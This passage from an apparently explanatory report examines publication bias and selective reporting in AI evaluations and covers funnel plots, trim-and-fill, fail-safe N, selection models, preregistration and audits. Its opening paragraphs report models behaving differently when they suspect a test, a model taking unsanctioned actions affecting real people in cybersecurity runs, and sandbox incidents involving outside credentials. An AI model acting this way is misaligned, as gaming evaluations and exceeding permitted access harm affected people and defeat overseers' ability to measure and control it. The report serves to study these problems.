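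The models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit found signs of this affecting a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43% comes from a general behavioural audit, so it can't be applied directly to the sandbox scenarios. But if a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, large and small tests will both understate its failure rate, and this will not make the funnel plot asymmetric.

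A failure rate is much easier to use when the counts behind it are published. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. That is 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. If all 43 runs used the same challenge, the interval applies to further runs of that challenge, not to cybersecurity tests in general.

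Mythos 5 has failure rates of 21% and 39% from two tests of whether it stays within its limits. The rates don't contradict each other, because the tests counted different things. In the institute's test, the model was deliberately given internet access, and the testers counted actions beyond the scope of the exercise. The sandbox test counted the use of outside credentials or files. An analyst who put both rates on one funnel plot would be measuring the difference between the tests.

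Knowing the count still doesn't help if the denominator includes cases in which the model could not have failed. Anthropic's first search for the incidents described earlier covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, or one in 47,000. Its later search covered about 481 million and confirmed four, or one in 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because Anthropic had deliberately widened the search to include material such as training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The four incidents are also not independent, because they all happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

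## What the test has found in published AI research

Experiments on people suit Egger's test better than benchmark scores do. Each team usually recruits its own participants, so chance errors in one experiment are unrelated to those in another, whereas the six benchmark differences that Liu and colleagues tested for each design choice all came from one set of models. Experiments also vary in size, and the comparison is usually simple, such as between students who used a chatbot and students who didn't. As in medicine, small experiments are easier to drop quietly than large ones.

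Three meta-analyses show how the test performs on such experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared the persuasiveness of language models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared students who learned with and without a language model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) studied people who did a task with help from an AI system. All three used Hedges' *g*, a standardised mean difference corrected for small samples. Positive values favour the use of AI.

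| Comparison | Results | Average *g* | *I*² | Egger *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion: language model against human | 12, from 7 studies | 0.02 | 76% | 0.018 |
| Students: knowledge and skills ("qualification") | 123 | 0.75 | 88% | 0.0003 |
| Students: communication and collaboration ("socialisation") | 11 | 0.75 | 81% | 0.80 |
| Students: autonomy and motivation ("subjectification") | 54 | 0.65 | 86% | 0.0016 |
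| Human with AI against the better of the two alone | 370, from 106 experiments | −0.23 | 98% | 0.44 |
| Human with AI against human alone | 370, from 106 experiments | 0.64 | 94% | 0.002 |

No row passes the earlier checklist, which requires an *I*² below 50%. Differences in true effects could therefore explain any of the four significant results. The persuasion results also come from fewer than ten studies, although the studies vary enough in size. They range from 300 to 4,511 participants, so the largest variance is about 15 times the smallest.

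### Persuasion and trim-and-fill

Hölbling and colleagues attribute their significant Egger test to the small number of studies and the differences between them, rather than to missing studies. They rate the risk of publication bias as low because a second method, trim-and-fill, added no studies. Their funnel plot also looked mostly symmetrical, except for a small experiment with a strong result for the language model, which they attribute to personalised arguments.

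That explanation is plausible, but they could have checked it by reporting how Egger's *p*-value changes when each study is left out in turn, as they did for the average. Adding the suspected causes to the regression would be difficult with only 12 results, because their model with three features (the language model, the type of conversation and the topic) already has six coefficients.

Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie introduced trim-and-fill in 2000. The analyst calculates the average effect and ranks all *n* results by their distance from it, with rank 1 for the nearest. On a symmetrical plot, the ranks above and below the average have similar totals. If *T* is the total on the side where the extreme results lie, the most common version estimates the number of missing results as:

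(4*T* − *n*(*n* + 1)) / (2*n* − 1)

The analyst rounds this number, sets aside that many of the most extreme results, recalculates the average, and repeats the process until the number stops changing. The analyst then restores those results and adds a mirror image of each on the other side of the average. For the ten gains in the worked example of Egger's test, trim-and-fill adds five results and lowers the fixed-effect average from 4.3 to 3.8 points.

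Trim-and-fill uses the standard errors to compute the average but not to rank the results, so it can miss a pattern that Egger's test detects easily. Suppose three large evaluations with a standard error of 1 point show gains of −1, 0 and 1, and seven small ones with a standard error of 2 points show gains of 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. Egger's test gives *p* far below 0.001. The random-effects average is about 4.3. Seven results are moderately above it, and three are below it, mostly by a wider margin. *T* is 29, so the estimated number of missing results is 0.3, which rounds to zero.

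Trim-and-fill therefore can't overrule Egger's test. When they disagree, the reader still has a small-study effect to explain. Trim-and-fill also doesn't count the results that are actually missing. It estimates that none are missing from the persuasion data, but four studies are absent from the plot. Hölbling and colleagues excluded them because the papers lacked the necessary statistics and the researchers they contacted didn't supply enough information. There may be nothing suspicious about these exclusions.

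### Students and fail-safe N

Huang and colleagues also found significant asymmetry in two of their three outcomes and concluded that it did not threaten their main findings. Trim-and-fill again added no missing results. For knowledge and skills, however, its estimate of zero had a standard error of 6.26, so a dozen missing results would be compatible with that estimate.

Their other argument is the fail-safe *N*, which Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979. It is the number of unpublished studies, with an average effect of zero, that would make the combined result non-significant. If *z* is each result divided by its standard error and *k* is the number of results:

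fail-safe *N* = (sum of the *z* values)² / 1.645² − *k*

Rosenthal suggested that a conclusion is safe if its fail-safe N exceeds 5*k* + 10, where *k* is the number of results. Huang and colleagues report 4,583 for knowledge and skills, against a threshold of 625, and 872 for autonomy and motivation, against 280. For communication and collaboration the figure is 34, below the threshold of 65, so they call that finding fragile. This is also the only outcome for which Egger's test found no significant asymmetry, but with 11 results the test had little chance of detecting any.

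The fail-safe *N* can be huge even when there is no effect. If the true effect is zero and researchers publish only results more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the average published *z* is 2.34, as calculated earlier. With 123 published results, the fail-safe *N* is about 30,000, far above the threshold, even though only about 4,800 studies went unpublished. The formula assumes that the unpublished studies average zero. Here they average slightly less than zero because the highest results were published, and that is enough to cancel the apparent effect.

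A very large fail-safe *N* can also be a reason to check the standard errors. *Effectiveness of intervention using artificial intelligence for students with disabilities* reports 26,220 for 16 papers and treats this as strong evidence against publication bias. To produce that number, the 16 papers' results would have to average 17 to 20 standard errors from zero, depending on whether the threshold was one-sided or two-sided.

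The standard error of a standardised difference depends on the difference itself. This may explain part of the asymmetry in the student data, because four-fifths of the studies had 100 participants or fewer and the average effects are large. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence as a possible source of error alongside publication bias, and includes MAIVE among its corrections.

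Huang and colleagues reported average effects by number of participants, which avoids the built-in link between an effect size and its standard error, but they did not run Egger's test with sample size as the predictor.

| Participants | Knowledge and skills | Autonomy and motivation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| 51–100 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| More than 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| *p* for the difference | 0.60 | 0.011 |

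For knowledge and skills, the effect barely changes with study size, which suggests that the formula accounts for much of the highly significant Egger result. For autonomy and motivation, the small studies do report larger effects. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that it is easier to develop students' independence in small programmes. That may be true, but a study's sample size doesn't measure the size of its classes, and selective publication would produce the same pattern.

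### Stronger corrections for the ChatGPT literature

In May 2025, a meta-analysis by Wang and Fan of 51 studies reported that ChatGPT had a large effect on students' performance (*g* = 0.867) and moderate effects on their perception of learning and higher-order thinking. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* corrected these results for publication bias. The effects shrank greatly, and the evidence of a benefit disappeared. The publisher retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. That wording suggests errors in the analysis, so the retraction doesn't by itself confirm publication bias.

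In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues did a much larger reanalysis, covering 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. They averaged over several statistical models and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. The corrected average effect was 0.196 standard deviations (95% interval 0.000 to 0.323), about a third of the uncorrected average.

The effects also varied widely. Bartoš and colleagues would expect a new study's true effect to fall anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9. This much variation makes the correction less reliable and the corrected average a poor guide to the effect of any particular use of AI. Still, the reduction is large enough that it is hard to accept the published averages, or to dismiss asymmetry in similar data on the grounds that trim-and-fill added no studies.

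*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI and mathematics learning, combined six selection models with PET-PEESE and found weak evidence against publication bias. Its corrected effect was 0.50, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.72. For learning to program, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) reports an Egger *p* of 0.585 and no indication of publication bias, though the test may have missed it. The average effect on learning to program is much smaller, between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on which study the analyst leaves out.

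More meta-analyses don't correct publication bias if they draw on the same published experiments. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had positive findings. NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who concluded that none of the meta-analyses in the sample had sufficiently assessed publication bias.

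The comparisons may also be less well defined than they look. *ChatGPT in Education* (2025) criticises vague treatments, mismatched control groups and tests with an unclear link to lasting learning. If the chatbot group also gets better teaching, the study will overstate the chatbot's effect even if researchers publish every result.

### Two answers from one set of human-AI experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They call the result "synergy" when the combination beats the better of the two alone, and "augmentation" when it beats the human alone. Egger's test gave a coefficient of −0.67 for synergy (95% interval −2.39 to 1.04) and 1.96 for augmentation (0.76 to 3.16). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers and journals care mostly about whether AI helps people, so selection for publication acts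 on augmentation.

An invented example shows how that could work. Suppose people alone score 70% on a task, the AI alone scores 80%, and people with the AI score 76%. In small experiments, each human group's average has a standard error of 3 points, while the AI's score is known exactly. If researchers publish only significant improvements over people alone, the average published improvement is 11 points instead of 6. About half of the extra 5 points comes from unusually good scores in the combined group, and the rest from unusually poor scores in the human-alone group. Only the combined group's scores affect the comparison with the AI, so the average published deficit is 1.5 points instead of 4.

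Selection on augmentation therefore tilts the synergy plot too, but less: in this example, the synergy coefficient would be about 0.7 times the augmentation coefficient. If lucky results explained the whole 1.96, the synergy coefficient should be around 1.4 where the AI is better than the human. Where the human is better, the two effect sizes are identical, so the synergy coefficient should also be 1.96. Both values are above the upper limit of 1.04 that Vaccaro and colleagues found, so something else probably contributed.

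The choice of baseline is one possible explanation. Synergy is measured against whichever scored higher, the human or the AI, and in a small experiment the higher score is often partly luck. If the two are equally good and their scores equally uncertain, the higher score is inflated by 0.56 standard errors on average. This makes synergy look worse in small experiments, which offsets the effect of selection. The built-in link works in the same direction, because it tends to push the coefficient up when effects are mostly positive and down when they are mostly negative.

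Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct the augmentation average of 0.64 for publication bias because many correction methods can overcorrect. Reporting a corrected estimate beside the original would have been more useful. Their argument about synergy is stronger. Researchers would presumably prefer to publish gains from combining humans and AI, so publication bias is unlikely to explain the negative average for synergy.

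However, their inclusion rule leaves a gap that no funnel plot would reveal. A researcher whose human-AI team did worse than the AI alone could omit the AI's own score and report only an improvement over the human. This meta-analysis would then exclude the paper. Vaccaro and colleagues note that studies of generative AI often leave out the AI-alone score.

### Why accuracy falls as medical datasets grow

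Saidi and colleagues studied a related pattern in machine-learning systems that diagnose brain disorders. In published studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, reported accuracy is lower for systems built on larger datasets. This is surprising because more data should improve a system, or at least not make it worse.

In these studies, a team with scans from *n* people uses some of them to train the system and the rest to test it, so a larger *n* improves both the system and the measurement. The number of questions in a benchmark affects only the measurement, because the model is already trained. If all groups test the same model, a benchmark funnel should therefore be centred on the same true score at every size, whereas a funnel of medical studies should shift towards lower accuracy in smaller studies.

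Saidi and colleagues start from a learning curve, *A* + *αn*^*β*. Both *α* and *β* are negative, so true accuracy rises towards the limit *A* as *n* grows. They add the inflation from overfitting described earlier, here written *ζ*/√*n*, and random error with a standard deviation of *c*₁/√*n*. In their model, a team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is lower for larger datasets.

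The table below uses the parameters of their first simulated problem (*A* = 0.78, *α* = −1.24, *β* = −0.76, *ζ* = 0.45, *c*₁ = 0.50), with invented publication thresholds of 78%, 76% and 74%.

| People in the dataset | True accuracy | Average after overfitting | Average published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| 200 | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 79% | 79% |

True accuracy rises by 5 points while published accuracy falls by 5. To recover the true curve from published results, Saidi and colleagues fit the parameters to both the average and the spread of the reported accuracies. They don't know the thresholds, so they substitute the lowest accuracy reported at neighbouring sample sizes. They use the spread because overfitting and selection both inflate accuracy most in small studies, but only selection removes the low results and so narrows the spread. The method can therefore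 fail if the errors aren't normally distributed or if studies differ in other ways.

In simulations, the estimated curves were close to the true ones. On real data, Saidi and colleagues compared their estimated limits with large studies published after the meta-analyses.

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Sample size of later study | Accuracy of later study |
|---|---|---|---|
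| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 85,721 | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 1,100 | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 1,026 | 75% |

The first two studies fall within their intervals, although both did better than the estimated limit. The autism study falls well below its interval, and Saidi and colleagues suggest that its system could be improved. A single study can fall short of what is possible, but the comparison is a weak test of the method if a result inside the interval counts as support while a result below it is attributed to a flaw in the study. The correction for autism may have been too small, or the large study may have had a harder task, for instance because its scans came from more varied patients and hospitals.

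## Other ways to detect withheld results

The corrections described so far infer missing results from published ones. The most direct alternative is to compare what a developer published with a list of the tests it planned or ran.

### Lists of tests made beforehand

If a developer registers 15 tests before releasing a model and publishes nine results, readers can tell which six are missing without standard errors or a funnel plot. The list of registered tests needs to be public, dated and specific enough to check, giving the model version, questions, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule for each test. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, recommend going further with registered reports. Reviewers judge the plan before the experiment, and the journal or conference then guarantees publication whatever the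 result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

Registration is rare in AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for reporting results and applies it to about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. The format includes a field for a preregistration link, which was empty for every benchmark. A few registrations may have been missed, because software filled in most fields from existing databases, which may not record such links.

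A few standards cover particular risks, such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which sets out what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with that standard and found that some of the recommended information was missing from all of them. The paper also urges developers to register in advance an "indicative" set of results that would signal a much higher risk than they expected. That would make a bad result harder to explain away, but a developer could still leave out a test.

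Many companies don't publish enough for such a comparison. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), four of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that the European Union and California require developers to disclose safety risks mainly for models trained with very large amounts of computing. They also examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that safety sections often gave general warnings without describing any test.

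Registration is also easier to abuse in AI than in medicine. A medical trial takes months and needs patients, so researchers can't easily run it in secret before registering it. An AI developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon and then register only the ones its model did well on. A registered plan is therefore more convincing if an outside group withholds the questions from the developer until after the registration date.

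An audit could find evaluations that nobody announced. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts get secure access to companies' confidential information, including records of computing use, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor could use computing logs to list the evaluations a company ran, then check that list against the company's publications.

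The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of leading models. The second, which they want the most advanced companies to reach soon, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth are not feasible yet, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception, so a company determined to hide a result might still succeed in the near term.

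Audits can also suffer from selective reporting. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can now strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Their proposed safeguards include letting auditors choose what to measure and using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

### Blank cells in a grid of results

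Readers without a list of tests can make a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and see which cells are blank. For *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which filled only 10.3% of such a grid. By comparison, a grid of 14 benchmarks from the independent tester Artificial Analysis was 64% full.

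A blank cell alone is therefore weak evidence that a result was withheld. It is stronger evidence if the model's other scores suggest that it would have done badly. Such predictions can be fairly accurate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested them in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, using a grid of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3% of the cells filled. They converted percentages to log odds and put all benchmarks on a common scale. They then fitted an average level for each model and each benchmark, plus two factors that let a model be better at some kinds of task than others. When they hid known scores and predicted them this way, the median error was 4.6 points.

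In this invented grid, Maths 2 scores are always 10 points below Maths 1 scores, and Coding 2 scores are 15 points below Coding 1 scores. Predictions for the blank cells are in brackets.

| Model | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| Q | 84 | 74 | 70 | 55 |
| R | 78 | 68 | 65 | 50 |
| S | 86 | blank (76) | 60 | blank (45) |
| T | 82 | 72 | 58 | blank (43) |
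| U | 70 | blank (60) | 72 | 57 |

The two blanks in the Coding 2 column would have been its two lowest scores, which would happen one time in 15 if two of the six cells were blank at random. The blanks in the Maths 2 column would have been its best and worst scores, which shows no pattern. If the analyst ranks the models in each column from lowest score to highest and adds up the ranks of all four blanks, a total this low or lower would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

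A bigger grid could give stronger evidence. With ten models and three blanks, the chance that the blanks fall on the three lowest scores is one in 120 if they are random. But the analyst has to choose the columns in advance, because in a grid with ten columns like Coding 2, there is about a 50% chance that at least one column will have its two blanks on the two lowest scores even if all the blanks are random.

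Blanks also have many innocent causes. The benchmark may be newer than the model, too expensive to run, or so easy by now that developers skip it. It may also require images that the model can't process. Specialisation is the hardest cause to rule out, because it can leave blanks where the scores would have been poor. Models S and T are good at maths and weak at coding, so their developers may have built them for maths and seen no reason to test coding thoroughly.

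An analyst can remove some of these cases, for example by excluding benchmarks that came out after the model. Checking which benchmarks the same developer reported for its previous model also helps. A benchmark that the developer drops between releases, while rivals still report it, is more suspicious than one the developer never used.

The predictions are themselves based on published scores. If developers withhold poor scores on a benchmark, the published scores make it look easier than it is, so the predictions for the blank cells will be too high and the analysis will be less likely to detect withholding.

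For public models, running the missing test is better than predicting its result. Outsiders have often run it already, and roughly half the scores in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's grid came from someone other than the model's developer. Using only these outside scores, an analyst could check whether models score lower on the benchmarks their developer left out than on the ones it reported.

### Independent reruns of published scores

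Analysts can also use reruns to test the scores that developers did publish. For each model and benchmark, the analyst subtracts the independent score from the developer's score, then averages the differences. This pairing removes differences in model quality and benchmark difficulty, which make funnel plots of AI results hard to interpret. The method also works when every test has the same number of questions.

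Suppose 25 developers each run a 100-question test ten times and publish the best score. With the random variation in answers from Miller's example, the published scores would be 6.3 points too high on average. One independent rerun per model would reveal this, because the average gap between the published and rerun scores would have a standard error of about 1 point.

Such pairs are scarce. In the collection behind *Evaluation Cards*, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations. Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases where more than one organisation reported the same measure for the same model, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (52%).

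That figure is less alarming than it looks, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. In Miller's example, two honestly reported runs of the same 100 questions would differ by more than 5 points nearly 40% of the time. Scores on large tests would vary much less, so the analyst needs the standard error of each difference before counting it as a discrepancy.

Differences in set-up, such as the test software, are the other main explanation, but readers usually can't check for them. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs that had both a developer's result and an outside one. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outside entries included 17% of them on average.

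If the developer does publish its settings, the tester can run the model twice, once with those settings and once with a common set-up used for every model. The gap then splits into two parts:

developer's score − common score = (developer's score − repeat score) + (repeat score − common score)

Suppose, for example, that a developer reports 84%, a repeat with the developer's settings gives 82%, and the common set-up gives 77%. The 2-point gap between the first two scores could be due to luck, selection among runs, or a change in the model since the developer tested it. The other 5 points come from the difference in set-up.

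A developer can also report selectively by trying several set-ups and keeping the one that gives the highest score. The tester can check for this by running rival models with the developer's settings. If they all gain about 5 points, the settings raise scores in general. If only the developer's own model gains, the developer may have tuned the settings to it, although different models sometimes do need different prompts.

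Testers can be selective too. A failure to reproduce a famous score attracts more attention than a successful rerun, so published reruns may exaggerate how often scores fail to reproduce. A tester can avoid this bias by rerunning every score in a release, or a random sample of them.

### Natural comparisons between groups of papers

Sometimes two groups of papers should report an outcome equally often unless researchers choose what to report based on the result. McGreivy and Hakim found two such groups in research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Machine learning is attractive there mainly for its speed, so the natural comparison is with the running time of standard numerical methods.

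Their first group was all 76 papers they could find that claimed a method was faster or needed less computation than a standard one. The second was a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers in the field know are much slower than standard methods at these problems.

| | Papers claiming a speed advantage | Papers on methods known to be slower |
|---|---|---|
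| Number of papers | 76 | 60 |
| Compare speed or cost in the abstract | 61 (80%) | 5 (8%) |
| Compare speed or cost anywhere | 76 (100%, by selection) | 7 (12%) |

The size of the gap is partly due to how McGreivy and Hakim chose the groups. The first group included only papers that compared speeds and found their method faster, while the second had no such requirement. A fairer first group would also include papers that never mentioned speed, and its percentages would be lower. The 12% figure is still informative by itself, because it means 53 of 60 papers on a slow method didn't report how its speed compared with that of standard methods. Some researchers may have thought the answer too well known to repeat. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

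McGreivy and Hakim also found that 60 of the 76 papers claiming an advantage (79%) compared their method with a weak baseline, such as a slow numerical method or one set to be far more accurate than necessary. No search for missing results would reveal this problem. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method performed better in seven.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything*, a November 2026 review of selective computation, covers 2,289 studies. It had no effect sizes for a funnel plot, so it compared preprints with journal and conference papers instead.

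Among studies that reported the direction of the outcome, 78.8% of the journal and conference papers claimed better quality, against 73.5% of the preprints. After adjustment for year and type of system, the odds ratio was 1.33 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.63). There was no such difference for computing cost (0.97) or speed (0.99). This pattern could arise because reviewers favour gains in quality, or because researchers send their better work to journals and conferences. The comparison can't detect results that nobody wrote up, since those are missing from both groups.

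The review also looked for outcomes that papers left out. Among studies of systems that blend several components, 47% didn't report the effect on computing use, compared with 19% of studies of systems that choose one component. Blending usually takes more computing, so these omissions may hide unfavourable results. But nearly half of all the studies reported at least one worse or mixed outcome, which suggests that researchers in this field don't routinely withhold all such results.

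### Selection models

A selection model describes both the results before anyone chose what to publish and the rule for choosing. In a simple version, estimates vary normally around a true effect μ, and groups publish only those above 1.96 standard errors. The probability density of a published result *y* is then:

*f*(*y*) = φ((*y* − μ)/SE) / (SE × [1 − Φ(1.96 − μ/SE)])

φ is the standard normal density, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in parentheses. The term in square brackets is the share of results that groups publish. The analyst finds the value of μ that makes the published results most likely. More flexible versions allow for groups publishing some non-significant results and estimate how often they do.

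Unlike Egger's test, this method can work when all the standard errors are equal. In the simulation of models A and B, groups with 100 questions published an average difference of 12.4 points, although the true difference was 5. Under the method's statistical model, the average published difference would be 11.6 points if the true difference, μ, were 0, 12.4 if it were 5, and 13.1 if it were 8. With enough published results, the analyst would therefore recover the true difference of 5 points.

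However, this method needs many published results. With 30, the average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the data would be compatible with any true difference from about 0 to 8. The formula would also be wrong if groups followed a different publication rule, such as publishing the best of several tries or anything that beat a rival's score.

The economist James Heckman developed a selection model that suits the grid of models and benchmarks, because it also uses the blank cells. It has two equations:

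a developer reports the score if *g* + *u* > 0

score = *f* + *e*

The analyst predicts *g*, the tendency to report, and *f*, the score, from known facts about the model and benchmark. The terms *u* and *e* are random, with correlation ρ, and *e* has a standard deviation of σ. If *u* has a standard deviation of 1, the average reported score is:

*f* + ρσλ(−*g*)

λ is the function used earlier to explain PET-PEESE. If ρ is positive, developers tend to report scores better than one would predict from the known facts.

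To estimate ρ reliably, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether a developer reports a score but doesn't affect the score itself. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, ran simulations with a ρ of 0.9. For the kinds of cases most likely to be missing, one version of the method produced 90% intervals that contained the true value 88.9% of the time when such a variable was available and 40.3% of the time when it wasn't.

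Howe then fitted the model without such a variable to results from Papers with Code, a public database of published benchmark scores. In eight of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ went to its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. Some of the other estimates looked more reasonable but had opposite signs, with 0.87 for a pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe suggests using conferences' page limits or benchmarks' release dates as the missing variable. Page limits seem the better choice, because a benchmark's age can affect scores directly if models have seen its questions in training.

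Published comparisons don't settle which correction an analyst should use. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, explain why simulation studies of statistical methods often disagree. The people who invent a method usually design the simulated data for testing it, and they may put less effort into setting up the competing methods. Complicated methods also sometimes fail to produce an estimate. These failures tend to happen on the hardest data, so ignoring them can make a method look better than it is.

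As a remedy, they propose that everyone test every method on a shared, growing collection of simulated data, and they built a prototype for corrections of publication bias. For AI results, the collection would need data sets with shared questions, related models and nearly equal standard errors. Until that exists, an analyst should report several corrections side by side and treat a large disagreement between them as a sign that the data can't support a precise answer.

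### Simulating full publication

An analyst who still wants to use Egger's test can replace its usual *p*-value with one computed from a simulation that copies the structure of the real data.

1. Keep the same models, benchmarks, numbers of questions and overlaps between question sets as in the real collection.
2. Generate new scores from plausible true scores, with realistic errors from questions, prompts and judges, and publish all of them.
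3. Run exactly the same version of Egger's test on the simulated scores.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often the intercept is at least as far from the simulated average as the real one is.

Comparison with simulated collections accounts for the artefact in the example of ten models on HumanEval, where the intercept was −16.5 although no results were withheld. Collections simulated with the same ten true scores would also have large negative intercepts, so −16.5 would not be unusual among them.

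*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a related method to look for strategic reporting. It divided benchmarks from 2024 onwards into those for which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score and those for which none had, then estimated models' general capability from each set. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress. To test whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the gap each time. The *p*-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, so the difference was not significant.

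This is weak evidence against strategic reporting, because the comparison used only 19 benchmarks. It also counted a benchmark as reported if any of the eight companies had published a score on it, so it could easily miss a company that skipped a test its rivals reported.

The analyst has to choose the true scores for the simulation, and usually takes them from the published results. If developers have withheld poor results, the simulated "full publication" will contain some of the same bias, and real suppression may look normal. Repeating the simulation with lower true scores for the small tests shows how much the conclusion depends on the chosen scores.
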